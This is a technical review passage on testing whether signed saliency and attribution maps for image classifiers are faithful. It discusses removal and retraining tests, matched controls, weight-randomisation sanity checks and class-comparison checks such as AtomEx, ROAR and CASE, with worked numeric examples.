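In one photograph, VGG-19 mistook a parachute for a balloon. The map shows the orange fabric as evidence for "balloon" and the ropes as evidence against it. In another, the network mistook an ox for a hartebeest, an antelope that always has horns in the training pictures. The map shows the horns as evidence against "ox".

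Yi and colleagues then gradually removed the negatively scored regions from ImageNet test pictures. The average probability of the network's top class rose, as the second prediction requires. This is good evidence that the negative scores are right on average, especially since removing part of a picture usually makes a network less confident. But the test is fairly easy for this map to pass, because each score is already the measured effect of removing one patch. The result mainly shows that these effects persist when many patches are removed together.

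Since the map explains a probability, some of its negative scores may only reflect evidence for another class. In a photograph of a bell tower, the clock gets a negative score for "bell cote" because it supports "analog clock".

### Unfamiliar pictures and matched controls

The main objection to removal tests is that the altered pictures are unlike the training pictures, so a falling score may reflect the strangeness of the picture instead of the loss of evidence. In an example from Yi and colleagues, VGG-19 assigned a probability of 0.44 to a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse. Replacing part of the bird with random noise lowered this to 0.19, but replacing part of the background lowered it further, to 0.16.

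Such a disturbance affects the three predictions differently. Suppose that altering any region of the dog picture costs the dog logit 1 point, in addition to the effect of the lost evidence:

| Region | True effect of removal | Measured effect | Measured effect minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | −6 | −7 | −6 |
| Whiskers | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Sky | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The disturbance makes supporting regions look more supportive than they are, opposing regions look less opposing, and the ignored sky look supportive. An opposing region with a true effect below 1 would even appear to support the class. Tests of negative scores therefore need more protection from the disturbance than tests of positive scores.

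A matched control measures the disturbance by altering a comparable part of the same picture. In the last column, the control is a region with no evidence, so its effect is −1. If the control covered supporting evidence, the correction would be too large.

The simplest control removes the same number of pixels at random. In *Seeing Why*, deleting the 5% of pixels with the highest evidence lowered the optical classifier's accuracy from 73.0% to 8.7%, while deleting a random 5% lowered it only to 70.6%. Disturbing the input can't alone explain a difference that large. But random pixels are scattered, so a better control for a compact region also matches the region's shape.

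### How AtomEx separates three kinds of region

Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, used shape-matched controls to test signed regions. AtomEx explains one class of a vision transformer at a time. It trains a small second model, the surrogate, to reproduce the transformer's yes-or-no decision about that class:

1. The transformer supplies a list of numbers describing each point on a 56 by 56 grid over the picture.
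2. AtomEx assigns each point to the most similar of 20 learned prototypes. Ten of these define groups that the surrogate can use, and the other ten are discard channels.
3. The surrogate receives only the maps of the ten usable groups, each multiplied by a learned positive or negative coefficient.

Nothing in the surrogate's discard channels reaches its output, so points there have zero attribution. By design, moving a point from a discard channel to a positive group can never lower the surrogate's score, and moving one to a negative group can never raise it. During training, a penalty on the borders of the usable groups encourages AtomEx to leave unneeded areas in the discard channels. In the models for beagles and school buses, the largest discard channel covered about 40% of the average picture, mostly ground, grass and sky.

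The surrogates agreed with the transformer on about 99% of decisions for both classes, with accepted and rejected pictures weighted equally. But a surrogate could reach the same decisions as the transformer in a different way. The signs and the discard channels describe the surrogate, so Tredowicz and colleagues tested the signs on the transformer itself.

### The sign test on the transformer

They edited every usable group that covered at least 1% of a test picture. To delete a group, they replaced its pixels with those at the same place in another picture. To insert a group, they pasted it into another picture. In both cases they measured the transformer's logit for the class minus its largest other logit. As a control, they applied the same edit to a region of the same shape elsewhere in the picture, with as little overlap as possible.

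They deleted positive groups from pictures of the class. Negative groups are rare in those pictures, so they deleted those from pictures of similar classes, which were other dog breeds for the beagle and other road vehicles for the school bus. In the table, a positive change means the margin moved in the direction the group's sign implies. The control's change is in brackets, and the percentages show how often a group's change was larger than its control's.

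| Edit | Beagle, change | Beagle, beats control | School bus, change | School bus, beats control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive group deleted, filled from another picture | 0.99 (0.42) | 66% | 1.20 (0.54) | 63% |
| Positive group inserted into another picture | 0.55 (0.42) | 57% | 1.58 (0.99) | 63% |
| Negative group deleted, filled from another picture | 0.50 (0.13) | 61% | 0.37 (0.16) | 57% |
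| Negative group deleted, filled with mean colour | 0.27 (0.09) | 53% | 0.23 (0.04) | 55% |
| Negative group inserted into a mean-colour picture | 1.33 (0.84) | 61% | 1.38 (0.77) | 68% |
| Negative group inserted into another picture | −0.22 (−0.16) | 46% | −0.08 (−0.06) | 48% |

Deleting a positive group lowered the margin about twice as much as deleting its control. The positive signs are therefore right on average, although for about a third of the groups, deleting the group lowered the margin no more than deleting its control.

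The negative groups did worse. When their pixels were replaced with pixels from another picture, 51% to 61% of the groups beat their controls, compared with 50% expected by chance. This range covers models trained with and without the border penalty. For beagles with the penalty, the 95% confidence interval is 57% to 64%, so there is some real effect. For school buses, the interval includes 50% once it also accounts for differences between training runs. The average changes look stronger than these percentages, which suggests that a minority of groups produced much of the effect.

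Tredowicz and colleagues conclude that the negative groups describe the surrogate and only partly the transformer. They claim support only for the direction of the positive groups. This seems right, since the result in the table's last row is even slightly opposite to the predicted direction. The test also leaves the third factor open, because it covers only the usable groups and so doesn't show whether the transformer ignores the areas in the discard channels.

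The contrast with the 2020 result is less surprising given that Yi and colleagues got their scores by removing patches from the classifier's own input, while the AtomEx surrogate learned only from the transformer's decisions on unedited pictures.

### Why negative signs are hard to confirm

Tredowicz and colleagues suggest that the margin is part of the problem, because the strongest rival changes from picture to picture. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of an ambulance logits of 9 for "ambulance", 8 for "minivan" and 5 for "school bus". The school bus margin is 5 − 9 = −4. If removing the red lettering lowers the ambulance logit to 7, the minivan becomes the strongest rival and the margin rises to 5 − 8 = −3, an increase of only 1 although the ambulance logit fell by 2.

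They therefore repeated the test on a chest X-ray network that has a separate logit for each finding, so the findings do not compete. When they deleted negative groups, the surrogate and the network moved in the same direction about 80% of the time, up from about 60% on ImageNet. But the signs were no easier to confirm. When they replaced the deleted pixels with pixels from another X-ray, 61% of negative groups beat their controls for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 56% for edema (fluid in the lungs).

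Changing rivals therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tredowicz and colleagues suggest that evidence against a finding is spread over all the normal anatomy, so replacing one part removes little of it. A replacement from another X-ray without the finding may also bring back the same evidence. Removing regions one at a time had the same limit with the photograph of two zebras, where either animal was enough for the class.

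### Repeating the test with different fillings

A second reply to the objection about unfamiliar pictures is to repeat the test with several fillings, since a sign that holds for all of them is less likely to be caused by any one filling. In the AtomEx test, 61% of negative groups for beagles beat their controls when the filling came from another picture, but only 53% did when it was the mean colour.

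In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with a ResNet-50 and found that the filling also changed how the methods ranked. They prove that this happens even for linear models. Setting an input to zero changes the output by the weight times the input, so gradient times input gets the best possible result. Adding random noise changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, which favours the plain gradient.

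Insertion gave more stable rankings, but for a questionable reason. The test starts with a picture that is all filling, so about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training pictures. Methods therefore score well if they quickly make the picture resemble the training pictures again. Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off among the existing fillings, in which those that removed more information produced pictures less like the training pictures. They propose filling with a picture made for each network that brings the activations in its second-to-last layer close to zero.

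Despite these problems, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still describes insertion and deletion as common practice. It uses two fillings because the results are sensitive to the choice. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes the measures as too unreliable for their rankings of attribution methods to be trusted. Using several fillings reveals this sensitivity but can't show which filling is right. The most defensible filling for testing signs is the map's own reference, combined with a matched control.

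*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises maps directly for the insertion curve and then examines the network's internal activity, because a partly filled picture can produce the right answer through a different internal computation. A good curve shows that the restored pixels are enough for a high score, but not that the network relied on them in the same way in the original picture.

### Retraining after removal

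The most thorough reply is to train a network on altered pictures, so that they resemble its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced this method, called remove and retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR replaces the highest-scored pixels of every training and test picture with the mean colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger fall in accuracy counts in the map's favour.

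A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the original fall therefore happened because the altered pictures were unlike those the network was trained on, not because information was missing.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. A removal test without retraining shows whether the existing network depends on the removed pixels, while ROAR shows whether a new network can still learn the classes from what remains. If the existing network relies on a watermark but the fur identifies the animal equally well, removing the watermark lowers the accuracy of the existing network but not of the retrained one. The reverse can happen when the removed region is informative but the existing network ignores it.

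An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows the difference. It has 16 inputs, of which four contain the signal, and all 16 share a source of noise. A deliberately bad ranking removed the 12 inputs without signal first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until the informative inputs began to disappear. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence for ROAR, because the ranking was completely wrong. But the 12 inputs are suppressors, which the best linear model uses to cancel the shared noise. The quick fall therefore correctly showed that the model used these 12 inputs, and the flat curve correctly showed that the information was in the other four.

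### Negative scores in ROAR

In ROAR tests on real photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. Cai and colleagues trace part of this to negative scores, a problem they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so strongly negative pixels stay in the picture and can reveal its class.

Suppose whiskers are visible in 60% of cat pictures and 40% of dog pictures, so they are weak evidence for a cat. ROAR removes them from the cat pictures, where the maps give them high scores, but leaves them in the dog pictures, where their scores are negative. Visible whiskers now occur only with dogs, so the new network can learn to recognise dogs by them, and the maps get a poor result because their signs were correct.

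This may also explain why squaring the scores raised all three methods slightly above the random ranking in Hooker and colleagues' experiments. Squaring discards the sign, so strongly negative pixels are removed along with strongly positive ones.

The pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class. If each dog map covers a dog-shaped area, the new network can learn to recognize dogs from the shape of the removed area. *Seeing Why* rejected ROAR for its own maps because the pattern alone was enough to identify the class.

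Cai and colleagues propose two remedies. One removes pixels by the size of their scores, regardless of sign. The other keeps the highest-scored pixels and removes the rest, so a good map should preserve accuracy. Under the second, integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient on all three datasets of small images, whereas under ROAR it ranked anywhere from best to worst. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels and found little difference between the methods, so this version may distinguish them less well on larger datasets.

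Cai and colleagues also suggest keeping the network's hidden layers fixed and retraining only the last layer, to stay closer to the original network. With a tenth of the pictures and a tenth of the training epochs (passes through the pictures), this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) still advises against ranking methods by ROAR alone, because the result also depends on the structure of the data and on how much a map varies between neighbouring pixels.

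Neither remedy tests opposing evidence. Removing pixels by the size of their scores treats supporting and opposing pixels alike, and keeping the highest-scored pixels discards the opposing ones along with the ignored ones. Full retraining couldn't test the second prediction anyway, because a region that lowers the dog logit in the original network may affect it differently in the retrained one.

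## Randomising the weights and changing the class

Removal tests change the picture but not the network. Two other checks keep the same picture and either replace the network's learned weights with random numbers or compare the maps for two classes. A map of what the network learned about a class should usually change in both checks.

### Replacing learned weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compute a map from a trained network, give some of the network's layers random weights, and compute the map again for the same picture and class. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what those layers learned.

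The experiments randomised the weights in two ways. The cumulative version began with the layer nearest the output and added one layer after another until the whole network was random. The layer-by-layer version randomised a single layer at a time and kept the learned weights everywhere else. The networks tested were Inception V3, randomised in 17 steps, and small networks that classify pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

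They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- **Rank correlation of absolute values:** whether the maps put the pixels in the same order by size, from 1 for the same order to 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.
- **Rank correlation with signs:** the same comparison without taking absolute values.
- **Structural similarity (SSIM):** whether small patches of the two maps have similar averages and vary together.
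- **Histograms of gradients (HOG):** whether the two maps have edges in the same places and directions.

Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when the whole network was random, while plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps after randomising several blocks, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

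They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The signs in these networks' integrated gradients maps differed from those in a properly trained network's maps, but the shape of the digit was still easy to see.

### Four pixels with the same sizes and different signs

Randomising the weights changes the slopes in gradient times input but not the pixel values. Suppose four pixels have brightness values of 2, 2, 1 and 1, and every slope is either 1 or −1.

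| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Correlation of absolute values | Correlation with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | – | – |
| First random network | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second random network | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The absolute values in all three maps are 2, 2, 1, 1, the same as in the picture. The first random network's map matches half of the signs in the trained network's map, which is the average expected by chance, and the second random network's map matches none.

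Sundararajan and Taly (2018) raised this problem in *A Note About*, a reply to an earlier paper by Adebayo's group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had reported that random and trained networks give similar maps. For integrated gradients on handwritten digits, Sundararajan and Taly traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis.

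Taking absolute values and counting pixels that the reference fixes at zero together raised the rank correlation between the maps. With a black reference, these are the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit picture. When scores are ranked by absolute value, these pixels tie for last place in both maps, so the correlation is about 0.98 even if the other 20% are in random order. When signs are kept, the zeros fall in the middle of the order, and this effect disappears if positive and negative scores are equally common.

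When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the non-black pixels, the correlation of absolute values fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. It stayed above 0 because bright pixels tend to get large scores with any weights. Multiplying the same pictures by unrelated random numbers gave a correlation of 0.42. When the signs were kept, the correlation between the maps fell to 0.

The longer paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports both kinds of correlation, so the two groups largely agree on the numbers. Adebayo and colleagues are right that someone looking at these maps could mistake a random network's map for a real explanation. But the signs depend on the learned weights, and a display of absolute values leaves out the signs.

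### DMBP with a random last layer

Ruiz and colleagues ran a shorter version of the test on DMBP, randomising only the last layer. The table gives the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. Guided Grad-CAM is guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM.

| Method | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
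| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| DMBP | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The correlations near zero are good evidence that DMBP maps don't mostly copy the picture, which was a reasonable suspicion because they show sharp edges, much like guided backpropagation maps. The correlations don't show an advantage over gradient times input, which DMBP is meant to improve on, because the signed correlation for gradient times input also falls to about zero when the top layers are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found rank correlations close to zero once the last layer was random.

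The result also does not show that DMBP labels its three parts correctly. A faulty version of DMBP that reversed every sign, so that supporting evidence appeared as opposing evidence, would get the same result, because reversing the signs in both maps leaves the correlation between them unchanged. Adding the same number to every score would not change the result either, as in the deletion test. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

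Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, found that pretraining ordinary networks made the maps depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently improve how well they matched annotated regions. One of their measures averages the share of positive score inside the region and the share of negative score outside it. For integrated gradients on pictures of pets, this measure was between 0.499 and 0.504 for all eleven networks, and random signs would give 0.5. A map can therefore clearly depend on the weights without its signs following the object. However, an animal's outline is only a rough guide to where the signs should change, since a network can find evidence against a class on the animal itself.

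### What should survive randomisation

A method whose maps change more when the weights are randomised is not always better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the randomisation test but well on a removal test. For the removal test, they replaced the 30 highest-scored patches of each picture with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

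Gradient maps of deep networks pass the randomisation test partly because they are noisy. Binder and colleagues prove that a map of unrelated random numbers gets close to the best possible SSIM result, because nothing in it stays the same.

Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact, and a correct map has to reflect that. Suppose the lower layers detect a snout with strength 3 and whiskers with strength 2 but don't respond to the sky. The top layer computes the dog logit as 2 × snout − whiskers, and randomisation changes the weights from 2 and −1 to −1 and 3.

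| | Snout | Whiskers | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map, trained weights | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| Correct map, random top layer | −3 | 6 | 0 |

The sky's score must stay at zero, whatever the top layers' weights, because those layers cannot respond to input that the lower layers have dropped. A method that gave the sky a new random score after each randomisation would seem more sensitive to the weights, but it would score ignored input incorrectly.

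Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. If one activation is ten times as large as another and each gets an independent random weight from a bell curve centred on zero, the smaller one makes the larger contribution only about 6% of the time. But random weights can easily reverse the signs of the contributions. Regions with strong activations therefore stay prominent in the map while their signs change, so the test is fairer with signed scores.

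Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, its 1,000 logits remained strongly related to the original ones, and its LRP maps hardly changed. The maps should have stayed similar, since the network was still doing nearly the same thing.

They conclude that the test should be used only to check whether randomisation affects the map, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest that randomising from the input upwards might be more meaningful, because it destroys the network's strongly activated features.

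The choice of pictures can also affect the result. When a photograph shows a single object, a trained and a random network may both produce a map of that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The trained networks' maps highlighted that object, while the random networks' maps looked clearly different. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

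### Randomisation results from 2026

In more recent tests, the answer depends heavily on the measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) introduces a vision transformer with built-in maps and compares the maps for 28 pictures before and after randomising all the weights. The last column is the overlap between the top 10% of positions in the two maps, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

| Map | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
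|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

By cosine similarity, the built-in map and RISE barely depend on the weights, but the other two measures show little or no similarity beyond chance. The cosine is high for any two smooth maps of positive numbers. For example, the maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, although they rank the pixels in opposite orders.

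*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward calculation that produces a map as a set of paths from the output to the pixels, each with a probability, and measures how much randomisation changes these probabilities. In a fully random ViT-B/16, they differed from the original probabilities by about as much as those of two random networks can differ from each other. Yet the map from the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1) had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map, disregarding sign. A similar map therefore doesn't prove that the weights played no part in the calculation. The paper accepts that the map still fails the test, which is what matters to someone who sees only the map.

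Zimmermann and Loho mention Binder's objection and use randomisation only as a complementary check. Cedro and Chlebus avoid the top-down order by randomising ten layers chosen at random. They measure the change as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation, which can miss sign reversals. For the second random network in the four-pixel example, every sign has flipped and the correlation is −1, but the measured change is 0.

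### Comparing the maps for two classes

Changing the class is closely related to randomising the last layer. Each class has its own set of weights there, so switching from a dog map to a cat map replaces the dog's weights with the cat's, while randomisation replaces them with random numbers. A method that doesn't respond to changes in these weights, such as guided backpropagation, can't distinguish the classes. But a method can pass the randomisation test and still give similar classes nearly the same map, because their weights may be much more alike than two random sets.

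Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested this by comparing the maps for a network's two highest-scoring classes. They took the highest-scored 5% of pixels in each map and computed the share that the two sets had in common. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%. This is a lenient threshold, since two unrelated maps would overlap by only about 5%. (Random noise would pass this test too.)

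They compared five class activation methods with CASE, their own variant of Grad-CAM, using correctly classified ImageNet pictures.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
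| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test but failed this one on three of the four networks. The choice of layer also affected the results. On DenseNet-201, all six methods passed with maps from the last convolutional layer, but only Score-CAM and CASE passed with maps from the normalisation layer that follows it.

CASE takes the gradient of the target class and removes the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient of three classes the network often confuses with it. Suppose the only rival to dog is cat. The dog logit has slopes of 1 for fur and 2 for a snout, and the cat logit has slopes of 2 and 0. The shared part is half of the cat's gradient, (1, 0), which leaves (0, 2) for the dog. CASE therefore gives fur zero, although fur raises the cat logit more than the dog logit. Using the gradient of the dog logit minus the cat logit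 would give fur −1. Like Grad-CAM, CASE ends with a ReLU, so it can't show opposing evidence.

The low overlap of CASE maps is partly due to the method's design, which removes what similar classes share. On VGG-19, removing the top 5% of pixels in the CASE map lowered the network's confidence by 0.132 on average, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM. The prediction does not always depend most on the regions that distinguish a class.

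### When two classes rely on the same region

If a photograph shows a dog and a cat and the maps for both classes highlight both animals equally, a reader can't tell which animal is evidence for which class. If the logits are 4 and 1, the difference between the two identical maps is still zero everywhere, so the maps can't explain the margin of 3.

A high overlap can still be correct. Suppose a photograph shows a beagle on grass, and the network's second choice is the English foxhound. The true contributions might be:

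| Region | Beagle logit | Foxhound logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Body | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both correct maps rank the head highest. If the top 5% of pixels all lie on the head and have the same order in both maps, the overlap is 100%, and the test fails two correct maps. This is probably common, since the two highest-scoring classes for a picture of one animal are often similar breeds. Williamson and colleagues expect the maps for a terrier and a poodle to differ less than those for an airplane and a barbell, but they apply the same 50% threshold to every pair.

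The overlap can also hide a difference in sign when it is computed from absolute values. If the head contributed 5 to the beagle and −5 to the foxhound, it would rank first in the beagle map and last in the foxhound map. With absolute values, it would rank first in both, and the overlap would be complete even though the head was evidence for the beagle and against the foxhound.

To check whether a high overlap is correct, one can replace the shared region, here the dog's head, with the reference values used for the maps and record both logits. If both logits fall, both classes rely on the head and the overlap is correct. If only the beagle logit falls, the foxhound map incorrectly shows the head as supporting evidence.
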